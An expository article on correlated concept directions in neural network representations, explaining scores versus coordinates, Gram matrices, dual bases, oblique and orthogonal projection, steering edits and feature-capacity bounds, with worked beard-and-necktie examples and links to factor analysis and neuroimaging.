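# Correlated learned directions in embedding spaces: how to project onto them and how to separate them

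## What learned directions are and what it means for them to be correlated

A learned direction is a vector, fitted from data, along which one concept varies in a neural network's internal representations. Researchers use learned directions to read how strongly an input shows the concept and to steer the network, which means pushing its internal state along the direction so that its output shows more or less of the concept. Directions for related concepts are often not at right angles, so reading one concept may also pick up the other, and steering along one direction may shift both.

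In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, beards and neckties often appear together because both appear on men. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) fitted a direction for each attribute and got similar directions for these two. (The label in the data is "No Beard", so the beard direction is the "No Beard" direction with its sign flipped.) When they pushed portraits towards "necktie", moustaches and eyeglasses also appeared.

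### Representations and the linear representation hypothesis

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. That list is the network's representation of the input at that layer, also called an "embedding" or "activation". The network's design determines how many numbers the list contains. In two language models studied in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026), the lists contain 3,072 and 8,192 numbers. A list of numbers is a vector, so each representation has a length, and we can measure distances and angles between representations, even in a space of 8,192 dimensions.

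The thought that concepts correspond to directions in such a space goes back at least to the word embeddings of the 2010s, which gave each word one vector. In those, "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single vector led from male words to female ones. The general claim now goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write it as a weighted sum:

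h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x) w₁ + ρ₂(x) w₂ + ρ₃(x) w₃ + …

Here h(x) is the representation of the input x, each ρ is a property of the input ("contains a dog"), and each w is the direction for that property. For a portrait, one term would represent the beard, another the necktie, and the remaining terms everything else about the face. A space of m dimensions can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If a network stores more than m concepts, which researchers call superposition, some pairs of directions cannot be perpendicular, even if the concepts have nothing in common.

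Researchers have not settled to what extent real networks follow the formula. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and they argue that much of this work states the claim too loosely to test. The strong version, that everything the network computes with has its own direction, already has known counterexamples. The weak version, that only some concepts have their own direction, can't be refuted, because any concept that fails can be left out of the "some". They recommend stating the claim for one feature in one model, at one layer and on one dataset.

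How well a linear classifier can read a representation can depend heavily on the choice of feature. Other researchers had trained a network on records of Othello games and tried to read the board from its representations with a linear classifier. The classifier scored 62 to 75 percent when distinguishing black from white stones, but 99 percent when distinguishing "my stone" from "your stone". Lee and colleagues also distinguish being able to read a concept from a representation from showing that the network uses the concept to produce its output. Papers tend to conflate these two claims, but only an intervention can establish the second.

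The days of the week are the best-known exception to the idea that each concept has a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the seven days in calendar order around a circle, and the months likewise. A single line cannot represent a cycle, because its ends are far apart while Sunday and Monday are neighbours. A circle does fit in a plane, and the researchers accept that these features are linear in the wider sense that they occupy a flat subspace of more than one dimension. Mistral 7B also uses the circle to compute answers. It correctly answered 31 of 49 questions of the form "two days from Monday is", and when the researchers overwrote the position on the circle in early layers, its answers shifted almost as much as when they replaced the whole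 layer. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, despite having the circle. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists other shapes, including a spiral for numbers and concentric shells for a token's position in a recurrent network.

The weekday exception now looks somewhat less unusual. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very late on Monday" lies a little towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, October 2026) reproduced the shift, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Moving the representation halfway towards the next day along the circle changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large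 move along a direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. So clock time seems to have an ordinary direction of its own, and the weekdays look like seven separate points with ordinary difference vectors between them. This result covers only one concept, whose values are discrete to begin with, and a concept such as colour might well behave differently.

### How researchers fit a direction

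The simplest method, the difference of means, subtracts the average representation of all portraits without a necktie from the average representation of all portraits with one. The baseline that Erogullari and colleagues use is a regression of the representations on labels of +1 and −1. Its solution is half the difference of the two means, whatever the proportion of portraits with neckties in the data.

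A second method trains a linear classifier to tell neckties from bare collars. The classifier multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The list of weights is the direction. Support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge regression all produce such weights. Because training selects weights that separate the two groups, the direction can include components from noise or unrelated features. It therefore generally differs in direction from the mean difference, even when both are computed from the same photographs.

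For language models, researchers often average the differences between opposites. Kozlowski and Boutyline took ten antonym pairs for each of their directions, such as good/bad and great/terrible. They computed a vector for each word from four prompts, subtracted within each pair and averaged the ten differences. Averaging tends to cancel whatever is peculiar to one pair. The nearest equivalent for faces would be pairs of portraits that show the same man with and without his necktie, which would hold the beard constant. Such matching can remove much of the unrelated variation. Gupta and colleagues took excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday, swapped in each of the other days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. This reduced the scatter among representations of the same day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius.

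A concept vector can also be obtained without labelled examples. Models such as CLIP learn to place images and captions in one shared space, so passing the word for a concept through the text encoder gives a vector for that concept (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024, *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*).

Whatever its origin, a direction w gives each representation z a score equal to the dot product w · z, which multiplies w and z entry by entry and adds up the products. If the necktie direction works as intended, a portrait with a high score along it should contain a necktie.

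### Co-occurrence, angle and covariance

The sentence "beard and necktie are correlated" can mean at least three things. The first is that people with beards in the photographs wear neckties more often than people without, which can be checked from the labels alone. The second is that the two learned directions form an angle of less than 90 degrees. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 when the vectors point the same way. After the directions are fitted, computing it doesn't require the photographs. The third is that portraits that score high for beard also tend to score high for necktie, which depends on both the directions and the photographs.

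Writers easily confuse these. Erogullari and colleagues compare a table of co-occurrences in CelebA with a table of cosine similarities and point out matching blocks of male and female attributes, which is a fair empirical observation. They also say that a cosine near 0 suggests independence, but that does not follow, as a short calculation shows.

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their own means. It is bilinear, as *Correlation Angles and Inner Products* (2011) lists among its basic properties, so the covariance of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum of covariances. A score is a weighted sum of the entries of the representation. Collect the covariances between all pairs of entries in a matrix Σ, and the covariance of the scores along two directions wᵢ and wⱼ is

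Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ) = wᵢᵀ Σ wⱼ

The angle between two directions depends on the dot product wᵢᵀ wⱼ, which is the same expression without Σ. The two expressions agree for every pair of directions, up to a common factor, only if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix. That would require the data to vary equally in all directions, which real representations do not.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 portraits show a beard and a necktie, 100 show only a beard, 100 show only a necktie and 700 show neither. The correlation between the two labels is 0.375. Suppose also that the network adds a vector b to the representation when there is a beard and a vector t when there is a necktie, that b and t are orthogonal and have length 1, and that nothing else varies. Here are three pairs of directions one might use on these portraits.

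| Pair of directions | Cosine similarity | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| b and t | 0 | 0.38 |
| b + 0.375t and t + 0.375b | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| b and t − 0.375b | −0.35 | 0 |

In the top row, the directions are orthogonal but their scores are correlated, because beards and neckties tend to appear together in the photographs. In the bottom row, the directions are about 111 degrees apart and their scores are uncorrelated. The direction t − 0.375b measures how much more necktie a portrait shows than we would expect from its beard.

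The middle row shows what the difference of means gives. In the example, half of the necktie wearers have beards, compared with one in eight of everybody else, so the average portrait with a necktie differs from the average portrait without one by t + 0.375b. The network stored the two concepts at a right angle, but the fitted directions are 49 degrees apart.

The labels become independent if the photographs are changed so that 40 show both a beard and a necktie, 160 only a beard, 160 only a necktie and 640 neither. If we keep the old directions, every cosine in the table stays the same, but the correlations of the scores become 0, 0.66 and −0.35. These equal the cosines because Σ is now a multiple of the identity in the plane of b and t.

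Teneggi and Sulam prove a general statement of this kind for full statistical independence, a stricter condition than zero covariance. In three or more dimensions, orthogonality of two vectors does not imply independence of the scores along them, and independence of the scores does not imply orthogonality of the vectors. Statisticians have long had to choose between orthogonal vectors and uncorrelated scores. *Correlated Components Analysis* (2018) describes a method for finding dimensions that repeat reliably across subjects. It requires uncorrelated scores because its components should carry independent information, but notes that another application might call for orthogonal vectors. The two properties are easy to confuse because a correlation coefficient can also be read as the cosine of an angle between two variables, where a right angle means "uncorrelated", but that angle is different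 from the one between the directions.

### Where the angle comes from

In the invented example, the tilt in the middle row came entirely from the fitting, but networks can also put related concepts at an angle themselves. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an early study of small artificial networks, reported that correlated features sometimes merge into one. Prieto and colleagues used more realistic data. They trained a small network to compress and then rebuild a record of which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. They found that overlap between the directions of words that often occur together can help the network, whereas the usual view treats any overlap as noise that the network must filter out. For example, "December" lies close to "Christmas", so the presence of one helps the network rebuild the other. When the network had 1,000 numbers to store the 10,000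 words, the months formed a circle, much like the one in language models. Clusters of related words were distinct with only 200 numbers and weaker with 800, but they returned when training penalised large weights. This network is very different from a language model, but it shows that non-orthogonal storage can be useful to a network.

A cosine of 0.66 between a fitted beard direction and a fitted necktie direction is therefore ambiguous. The sample of photographs may have mixed two perpendicular directions, the network may represent the two concepts with directions that aren't perpendicular, or both. Rotating the fitted directions apart by equal amounts until they are perpendicular would recover b and t exactly in the tidy example, but would misdescribe a network that stores the two concepts close together.

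Correlated directions for beards and neckties raise several practical questions. How can one measure how much of each a new portrait contains when each score includes a share of the other, and should the projection be orthogonal or oblique? How can one add a necktie without changing the beard? If the only available photographs tend to show beards and neckties together, can any method separate the two directions, and how would one know that it had found the right ones?

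## The algebra of orthogonal and oblique projection

Suppose a network's beard and necktie directions are 53 degrees apart. Measuring how much of each concept a new portrait shows takes two operations, both called "projection". The first discards the part of the portrait's representation that lies outside the span of the two directions, and is usually orthogonal. The second divides the rest between beard and necktie, and is oblique whenever the directions are not at right angles.

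### Projecting and dividing

A projection is a linear map P that gives the same result applied twice as applied once, so P² = P. An orthogonal projection moves each point perpendicular to the target subspace, to the nearest point in it. An oblique projection moves points along a fixed direction that is not perpendicular to the target, as a low sun casts the shadow of a pole's tip far from the pole's base.

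Put the learned directions side by side as the columns of a matrix A. Their span is the set of all their weighted sums. Provided that no direction is itself a weighted sum of the others, the orthogonal projection of a representation x onto the span is

Px = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀx

This is a single vector, and it doesn't yet show how much belongs to each direction. The weights do that:

c = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀx

These weights are the coordinates of x, and multiplying them by the directions gives the projection back, Px = Ac.

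In a toy network whose representations have three numbers, the beard direction is a₁ = (1, 0, 0), the necktie direction is a₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a portrait has the representation (2.6, 0.8, 5). Projecting the portrait orthogonally onto the span of a₁ and a₂ removes the 5, which stands for everything else about the picture, and leaves (2.6, 0.8, 0). This vector equals 2a₁ + a₂, and no other weighted sum of the two directions produces it. Moving from this point parallel to a₂ until reaching the line of a₁ isolates the beard part, 2a₁. This second projection is oblique because the path doesn't meet the line at a right angle.

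### Scores, the Gram matrix and the dual basis

The third number is no longer needed, so let the beard direction be a₁ = (1, 0), the necktie direction be a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the portrait be x = 2a₁ + 1a₂ = (2.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. The portrait's scores, which are its dot products with the two directions, are 2.6 for beard and 2.2 for necktie. Its coordinates, which are the coefficients of a₁ and a₂, are 2 and 1.

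The scores are too high because each includes part of the other concept. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2026) gives the general formula. If h = au + bv, where u and v have length 1, then the dot product of h with u is a + b(u · v), and the second term is cross-talk. Here the beard score is 2 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.6. The necktie score is 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2, and more than half of it comes from the beard.

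The matrix AᵀA in the formulas above holds the dot products of all pairs of directions and goes by the name of Gram matrix, G for short. In the example it has 1 on the diagonal and 0.6 in the other two places. It converts one kind of measurement into the other:

scores = G × coordinates, and coordinates = G⁻¹ × scores

The inverse has 1.5625 on the diagonal and −0.9375 elsewhere. So the beard coordinate is 1.5625 × 2.6 − 0.9375 × 2.2 = 2, and the necktie coordinate is 1.5625 × 2.2 − 0.9375 × 2.6 = 1. Anyone who has the scores and the directions' dot products can therefore compute the coordinates without using the representation.

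One can also read a coordinate with a single dot product, but the vector must be different from the direction itself. The columns of AG⁻¹ are such vectors. In the example they are

b₁ = (1, −0.75) and b₂ = (0, 1.25)

Together, b₁ and b₂ form the dual basis. The vector b₁ has dot product 1 with the beard direction a₁ and 0 with the necktie direction a₂, and b₂ has the reverse. Their dot products with x are 2 and 1, as expected. To measure the beard component without including any of the necktie component, b₁ has to be perpendicular to a₂, which puts it 37 degrees away from a₁.

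A beard score depends only on the portrait and the beard direction, but a beard coordinate also depends on which other directions are in A. If A contains only the beard direction, the formula returns 2.6, the ordinary score. This is a simple case of a result in *PaCE* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for removing unwanted concepts from language model representations. In that method, oblique projection reduces to orthogonal projection if the list contains only the concepts to be removed and the fit has no penalty on the weights.

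A concept missing from the list can also distort the coordinates. Suppose we restore the third number and the portrait contains one unit of eyeglasses, with the direction (0.5, 0, 0.87). If A has only beard and necktie, the beard coordinate is 2.5, because half a unit of the eyeglasses lies along the beard direction.

The algebra also can't correct a direction that was wrong to begin with. In the earlier sample of 1,000 photographs, each fitted direction contained 0.375 units of the other concept, although the network stored the two at a right angle. Along those fitted directions, a portrait with a beard and no necktie has scores of 1 and 0.375 and coordinates of 1.16 and −0.44, because the coordinates overcorrect for an overlap that the network doesn't have.

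### Changing one concept

We can remove the beard from x in two ways. Orthogonal removal uses the full score and subtracts 2.6a₁, while oblique removal uses the coordinate and subtracts 2a₁. The table shows both results, along with the effect of adding a unit of a₁ or of its dual vector b₁ instead.

| Edit of x | Scores (beard, necktie) | Coordinates (beard, necktie) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6, 2.2 | 2, 1 |
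| Remove a₁ orthogonally | 0, 0.64 | −0.6, 1 |
| Remove a₁ obliquely | 0.6, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Add a₁ | 3.6, 2.8 | 3, 1 |
| Add b₁ | 3.6, 2.2 | 3.5625, 0.0625 |

After orthogonal removal the beard score is 0, but the beard coordinate is −0.6 because the subtraction removed too much. Luo and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a representation of "red apple". The directions for "red" and "apple" overlap, so removing "red" orthogonally also removes part of "apple". Oblique removal leaves exactly the necktie, a₂, which itself scores 0.6 along the beard direction, so a classifier that uses a₁ would still register that score.

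Adding a₁ changes the coordinates by (1, 0) and the scores by (1, 0.6), so the necktie coordinate stays fixed. Adding b₁ changes the scores by (1, 0) and the coordinates by (1.5625, −0.9375), so the necktie score stays fixed, but in this portrait the change removes nearly all of the necktie coordinate. Either addition could be described as "changing only the beard", so the phrase is ambiguous unless we specify whether the other scores or the other coordinates must stay fixed.

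Two recent papers on language models make opposite choices. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) steers answers to questions about climate towards values such as factual accuracy or social justice. A user requests an emphasis for each value, and the method multiplies the list of requests by G⁻¹ before adding up the directions, so that the scores change by exactly the requested amounts. If the user requests only one value, the method adds that value's dual vector, b₁ in the example.

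Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, change some coordinates while holding the others fixed. They project a representation onto the span of the steering directions and set the remainder aside. They then compute the coordinates within the span, change the chosen ones, convert back and add the remainder. They call this "orthogonalization" because the directions become perpendicular axes when one plots the coordinates on a grid. But in the model's own space, the directions keep their original angles. Those for seeking power and for coordinating with other AI systems still have a cosine of 0.87, an angle of about 30 degrees.

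If the edit is a plain addition, this round trip makes no difference, because raising the first coordinate by 1 and converting back is the same as adding a₁. The coordinates matter when a method sets a concept to a target value, as Ogasawara and colleagues prefer to do. Suppose we want a beard score of 0 and a necktie score of 2.2. Moving along a₁ until the beard score is 0 lowers the necktie score to 0.64. Moving along a₂ until the necktie score is back at 2.2 then raises the beard score to 0.94. In the opposite order, the necktie score would end up wrong instead. Ogasawara and colleagues prove that setting coordinates never has this problem, so the order of the edits does not matter. The same is true of setting scores by moving along the dual vectors, because moving along b₁ does not change the necktie score.

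The choice between the two should depend on how the rest of the network uses the representation. If a later layer detects neckties by taking the dot product with a₂, adding a₁ will make it detect more necktie, so b₁ is the safer vector. If it takes the dot product with b₂, adding a₁ has no effect on the result, while adding b₁ removes most of the necktie. The algebra doesn't determine which of these a real network does. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is exact only for the geometry of the directions, because the computation that produces the text is nonlinear. Methods that erase a concept may also use the covariance of the data to choose the direction of an oblique projection.

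### The same distinction in factor analysis

Psychologists have long had names for these two kinds of measurement. Factor analysis explains people's results on many tests by a few underlying factors, such as verbal and numerical ability. Early methods made the factors uncorrelated. In 1935 L. L. Thurstone argued for oblique factors, which may correlate, because they made it easier to reach what he called simple structure, where each test depends on only a few factors.

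With oblique factors, an analyst has to report two tables. The pattern matrix contains the weights that combine the factors into each test result, which correspond to coordinates. The structure matrix contains the correlations between tests and factors, which correspond to scores. Multiplying the pattern matrix by the matrix of correlations among the factors gives the structure matrix, just as multiplying coordinates by G gives scores.

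Suppose that verbal and numerical ability correlate at 0.6 and that a vocabulary test has pattern weights of 0.7 on verbal ability and 0 on numerical ability. Its structure entries are then 0.7 and 0.42. The test doesn't draw on numerical ability, but its scores correlate with it at 0.42 because people who are good with words tend to be good with numbers. A reader who mistook the structure matrix for the pattern matrix would wrongly conclude that the test involves arithmetic. The two matrices are identical when the factors are uncorrelated.

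The parallel is limited because the matrix that links the two tables in factor analysis contains correlations across people, while G contains cosines between directions in a network, and neither determines the other.

### What separation costs

Separating similar directions makes the result more sensitive to noise. Assume that every entry of the representation contains independent noise with the same variance. A score along a direction of length 1 then has that same variance. A coordinate is a dot product with a dual vector, which is longer, and its noise variance grows with the square of the length. For two directions with cosine c, the diagonal of G⁻¹ gives the factor:

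1/(1 − c²)

The noise variance grows by a factor of 1.56 at a cosine of 0.6, 4.1 at 0.87 and 10.3 at 0.95. Only the part of the beard direction perpendicular to the necktie direction distinguishes the two. At a cosine of 0.95, that part has a length of 0.31, so getting a full unit of beard means magnifying it about 3.2 times, which magnifies the noise too.

The errors in the two coordinates also have a correlation of −c, so noise that makes the beard coordinate too high tends to make the necktie coordinate too low. At a cosine of 0.95, the sum of the two coordinates has only 1.03 times the noise variance of a single score, while their difference has 40 times the noise variance of a single score. One can therefore measure the total amount of beard and necktie quite well, but can measure only poorly how it splits between the two.

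Edits become more extreme in the same way. At a cosine of 0.95, raising the beard score by 1 without changing the necktie score requires adding 10.3 units of the beard direction and subtracting 9.7 units of the necktie direction. These large coefficients also magnify any error in the fitted directions.

With more than two directions, c² becomes the share of a direction's squared length that lies in the span of all the others. Pan and colleagues publish the cosines between their four value directions in the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so this share can be calculated for real steering directions. They obtained each direction by subtracting the model's average representation under a neutral prompt from its average under a prompt to speak for that value.

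| Value | Cosines with the other three | Noise variance of the coordinate, relative to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.54 to 0.62 | 1.7 |
| Technology and economics | 0.62 to 0.77 | 3.0 |
| Social justice | 0.54 to 0.87 | 4.7 |
| Ethics of the future | 0.55 to 0.87 | 4.5 |

The last column is calculated from the rounded cosines and assumes equal noise in every entry. To raise only the social justice score by 1, one would have to add about 4.7 units of its direction and subtract 3.1 units of future ethics and 1.2 units of technology and economics. Much of the overlap comes from a component that all four directions share, which Pan and colleagues interpret as a general tendency to be opinionated. The correction removes this shared component. The directions they fitted with logistic regression on the same model had cosines of at most 0.21, so separating those would amplify noise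 very little.

The condition number of G, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, is a common measure of this difficulty. It is 1 for perpendicular directions of equal length. For two directions of length 1 with a positive cosine c, it is (1 + c)/(1 − c), which is 4 in the worked example and 39 at a cosine of 0.95. Pan and colleagues report 24.4 for their four values and 329.7 when they steer with twelve. For values whose directions nearly coincide, they propose adding a small number to the diagonal of G before inverting it, which makes the correction milder but leaves some cross-talk.

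### Making the directions perpendicular

A researcher may prefer to replace the directions with perpendicular ones, so that scores and coordinates agree. There are many ways to do this, and they give different values for the same portrait.

The Gram–Schmidt process takes the directions in order. It keeps the first unchanged, then subtracts from each later direction its components along those already produced and rescales the remainder to length 1. The result depends on the order, as *Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification* (2025), a quantum physics paper, illustrates with two vectors. Symmetric orthogonalisation, which goes back to Löwdin, treats all directions alike, so their order makes no difference. *LOCU* (2026), which applies it to training under several constraints, writes it as E = SG^(−1/2), where the columns of S are the original directions.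 For two directions, it rotates them apart by equal angles, 18.4 degrees each in the example.

| Method | New beard axis | New necktie axis | Readings of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram–Schmidt, beard first | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2.6, 0.8 |
| Gram–Schmidt, necktie first | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.6, 2.2 |
| Symmetric | (0.95, −0.32) | (0.32, 0.95) | 2.21, 1.58 |

None of the rows matches both scores (2.6 and 2.2) or both coordinates (2 and 1). Gram–Schmidt assigns everything the two concepts share to the first one and leaves only the remainder for the last. Putting the beard first is useful for measuring what the necktie adds once the beard is accounted for. Without such a reason the order is arbitrary, and reversing it here changes the beard reading from 2.6 to 1.6. The last axis always points along its concept's dual vector, so the necktie reading of 0.8 in the top row is the true coordinate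 of 1 in a different unit.

Symmetric orthogonalisation gives the set of perpendicular directions closest to the originals in total squared distance. With two directions, each new axis lies halfway between the original direction and its dual vector. A portrait with one unit of beard and no necktie would get a necktie reading of 0.32, between its coordinate of 0 and its score of 0.6. Whether this intermediate reading is an improvement depends, as before, on whether the overlap came from the fitting or from the network itself.

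### More directions than dimensions

All of this requires that no direction is a weighted sum of the others, and that condition always fails when there are more directions than dimensions. Suppose we add a third direction, a₃ = (0, 1), to the plane of the example. Since a₂ = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₃, the portrait x = 2a₁ + a₂ can also be written as 2.6a₁ + 0.8a₃, or as infinitely many other combinations of the three directions. The Gram matrix no longer has an inverse, and the amount of necktie in the portrait is undefined until we add a rule for choosing among these combinations.

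One rule chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse computes. In the example these are 1.94, 1.10 and −0.08, so all three weights are non-zero. Another rule chooses the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours solutions with few non-zero weights and here gives 2, 1 and 0. Luo and colleagues, who work with 40,000 concept directions, combine the two penalties to get sparse weights. Each rule is an assumption about how the network builds its representations, and we can't confirm it from the representation alone.

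Dot-product scores avoid the problem because they are always defined, but the cross-talk remains. Svozil estimates that when k features of similar strength are active at once and their directions are effectively random in d dimensions, the typical error is about √(k/d) times the strength of a single feature. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.16, which is acceptable for many purposes. Directions for related concepts are not random, though, and their contributions may add up instead of cancelling.

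*The POLAR Framework* (Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to make word embeddings readable by placing each word on many meaningful scales, such as cold–hot and soft–hard. It defines each axis by subtracting one antonym's vector from the other's. It then uses the pseudoinverse to compute a word's coordinates, which are the weights that rebuild its embedding as a weighted sum of the axes, rather than taking the embedding's dot product with each axis.

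The embeddings had 300 dimensions and there were 1,468 antonym pairs, so many sets of coordinates reproduce the same embedding. The pseudoinverse selects the set with the smallest sum of squares. Each coordinate equals the dot product of its axis with the vector (AAᵀ)⁻¹x, so it is an ordinary score computed after a linear transformation of the embedding. That transformation depends on all 1,468 axes, so adding or dropping a pair can change a word's position on every scale.

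The results became unreliable as the number of pairs approached 300. Mathew and colleagues attributed this to nearly linearly dependent axes and left that region out of their plots. With about 300 axes there is roughly one solution, and its weights may have to be very large. Adding many more axes allows many solutions, and the pseudoinverse can give one with small weights, which would explain why the results improved again when antonyms were added.

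If the axes span all 300 dimensions, the transformation loses no information, because the coordinates are enough to rebuild the embedding. But it changes the angles between word vectors. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, the rank correlation between cosines and ratings rose from 0.374 to 0.455 for the GloVe embeddings and fell slightly, from 0.442 to 0.433, for Word2Vec.

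Mathew and colleagues also asked three people to choose the five scales that best described each of 100 words. The ten options were POLAR's top five and five random scales from the bottom half of its ranking. The people's first choice was among POLAR's five for 88 percent of the words, against 50 percent by chance. The large coordinates are clearly related to meaning. But the alternatives were weak, and the options did not include the scales with the highest plain dot products, so the test can't show whether coordinates are better than dot products for choosing scales.

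## Why the direction that detects a feature differs from the direction that carries it

In the worked example, the network adds a₁ = (1, 0) to the representation when there is a beard, but the vector that measures the beard without picking up the necktie is b₁ = (1, −0.75), 37 degrees away. Any network that stores concepts in directions that aren't perpendicular needs two vectors per concept, one to add it and one to measure it. A classifier trained to detect beards tends towards b₁, but adding a beard requires a₁. If beards and neckties also tend to appear together in the photographs, the usual estimates of a₁ are mixtures of a₁ and the necktie's direction.

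### Two vectors for each feature

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation is the weighted sum of directions described earlier, which they write as

x = Az

where z lists the values of the features for an input and the columns of A are the representation vectors a₁, a₂ and so on. Linear accessibility is the claim that each feature i also has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with x returns the feature's value to within a small error. With the probe vectors as the columns of a matrix B, the full set of readings is BᵀAz.

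Written out, the reading of feature i is

bᵢ · x = z₁(bᵢ · a₁) + z₂(bᵢ · a₂) + …

One unit of another feature j therefore changes the reading of feature i by bᵢ · aⱼ, which Garg and colleagues call interference. For accurate readings, bᵢ · aᵢ must be close to 1 and bᵢ · aⱼ close to 0 for every other feature j. This condition doesn't include the angle between the representation vectors aᵢ and aⱼ. In the worked example, both readings are exact even though a₁ and a₂ have a cosine of 0.6.

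Much stranger arrangements also work. Take four perpendicular vectors of length 1, called c₁, c₂, p and q, and let

a₁ = c₁ + 3p, a₂ = c₂ + 3p

b₁ = c₁ + 3q, b₂ = c₂ + 3q

Then b₁ · a₁ = 1 and b₁ · a₂ = 0, so the readings are again exact. But the two representation vectors have a cosine of 0.9, as do the two probe vectors, while a feature's own representation and probe vectors have a cosine of only 0.1. In Proposition 9, Garg and colleagues replace the exactly perpendicular vectors in this construction with nearly perpendicular ones. They prove that a network could then store many more features than it has dimensions, with the cosines between representation vectors and between probe vectors arbitrarily close to 1, and the cosine between a feature's own representation and probe vectors arbitrarily close to 0.

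This proves that such arrangements are possible, but gives no reason to expect them in real networks. The 3q in the probe vectors adds noise to the readings but no signal. In the small example, the dual basis reads the same two features with vectors of length 0.73 instead of 3.16, which reduces the noise variance by a factor of 19.

Proposition 11 shows that limiting the vectors' lengths rules out such arrangements. If no representation or probe vector is longer than γ and reading errors are negligible, the cosine between a feature's two vectors is at least 1/γ², and the cosine between two different features' representation vectors is at most √(1 − 1/γ⁴). At γ = 1, each feature's two vectors coincide, and different features' representation vectors are at right angles. In the beard example, we can choose units that give all four vectors a length of 1.12. The limits then equal the example's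 cosines, 0.8 and 0.6, so two features whose representation vectors have a cosine of 0.6 can't be read exactly if all four vectors are shorter.

### How many features linear reading allows

Suppose a layer holds d numbers and stores m features, of which at most k are non-zero for any one input. Garg and colleagues ask how large d must be for all readings to be accurate to within ε.

Classical results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions suffice if the reading method can be non-linear. The earlier rule of choosing the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values is one example. If each reading must be a single dot product, on the order of k² log m dimensions suffice, and at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. These bounds omit constant factors, which depend on ε in the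 linear case.

In both cases the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of m, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Doubling k, the number of active features, roughly doubles the dimensions needed for non-linear reading but roughly quadruples them for linear reading.

The square comes from adding up interference. If k features are active and their total interference has to stay below ε, it is enough for each to contribute less than ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions have dot products of roughly 1/√d, so d has to grow with (k/ε)². The proof uses one random vector per feature, both to represent the feature and to read it. For a million features with 10 active at once and an allowed error of 0.5, its formula gives about 22,000 dimensions. Doubling the number of active features to 20 raises this to about 88,000, while keeping 10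 active but increasing the total to a trillion raises it only to about 44,000.

These figures guarantee accuracy for every possible set of active features, including sets whose interference all has the same sign. Interference is usually much smaller on typical inputs. For 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, Svozil estimated a typical error of 0.16, whereas guaranteeing that every error stays below 0.5 would require about 2.2 million dimensions. The two results are compatible because some errors are much larger than the typical one. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 1,400 of a million features will be off by more than 0.5 on any given input.

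A network could also apply a threshold to each reading, since it often only has to detect whether a feature is present. Garg and colleagues prove that the same lower bound holds for features that are either present or absent, so a threshold or a monotonic activation function after each dot product doesn't substantially increase the capacity.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had already encountered the difference between the two vectors when they used classifiers to interpret brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn that a surgeon who relied on classifier weights to locate a brain function might cut in the wrong place.

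In the simplest example from Haufe and colleagues, one electrode records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first isolates the brain signal, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). The second electrode gets as large a weight as the first, although it records no brain signal. Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, because they describe how to extract the signal. They call (1, 0) a pattern, because it describes where the signal is present. Filters correspond to probe vectors, and patterns to representation vectors.

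The channel that looks useless can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the first channel correlates with the experimental condition at 0.83 and the second at 0.04. The best combination gives the second channel twice the weight of the first and raises the correlation to 0.92. This works because the noise in the two channels is correlated, so the second helps cancel it.

Filters can be converted into patterns with the formula

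A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹

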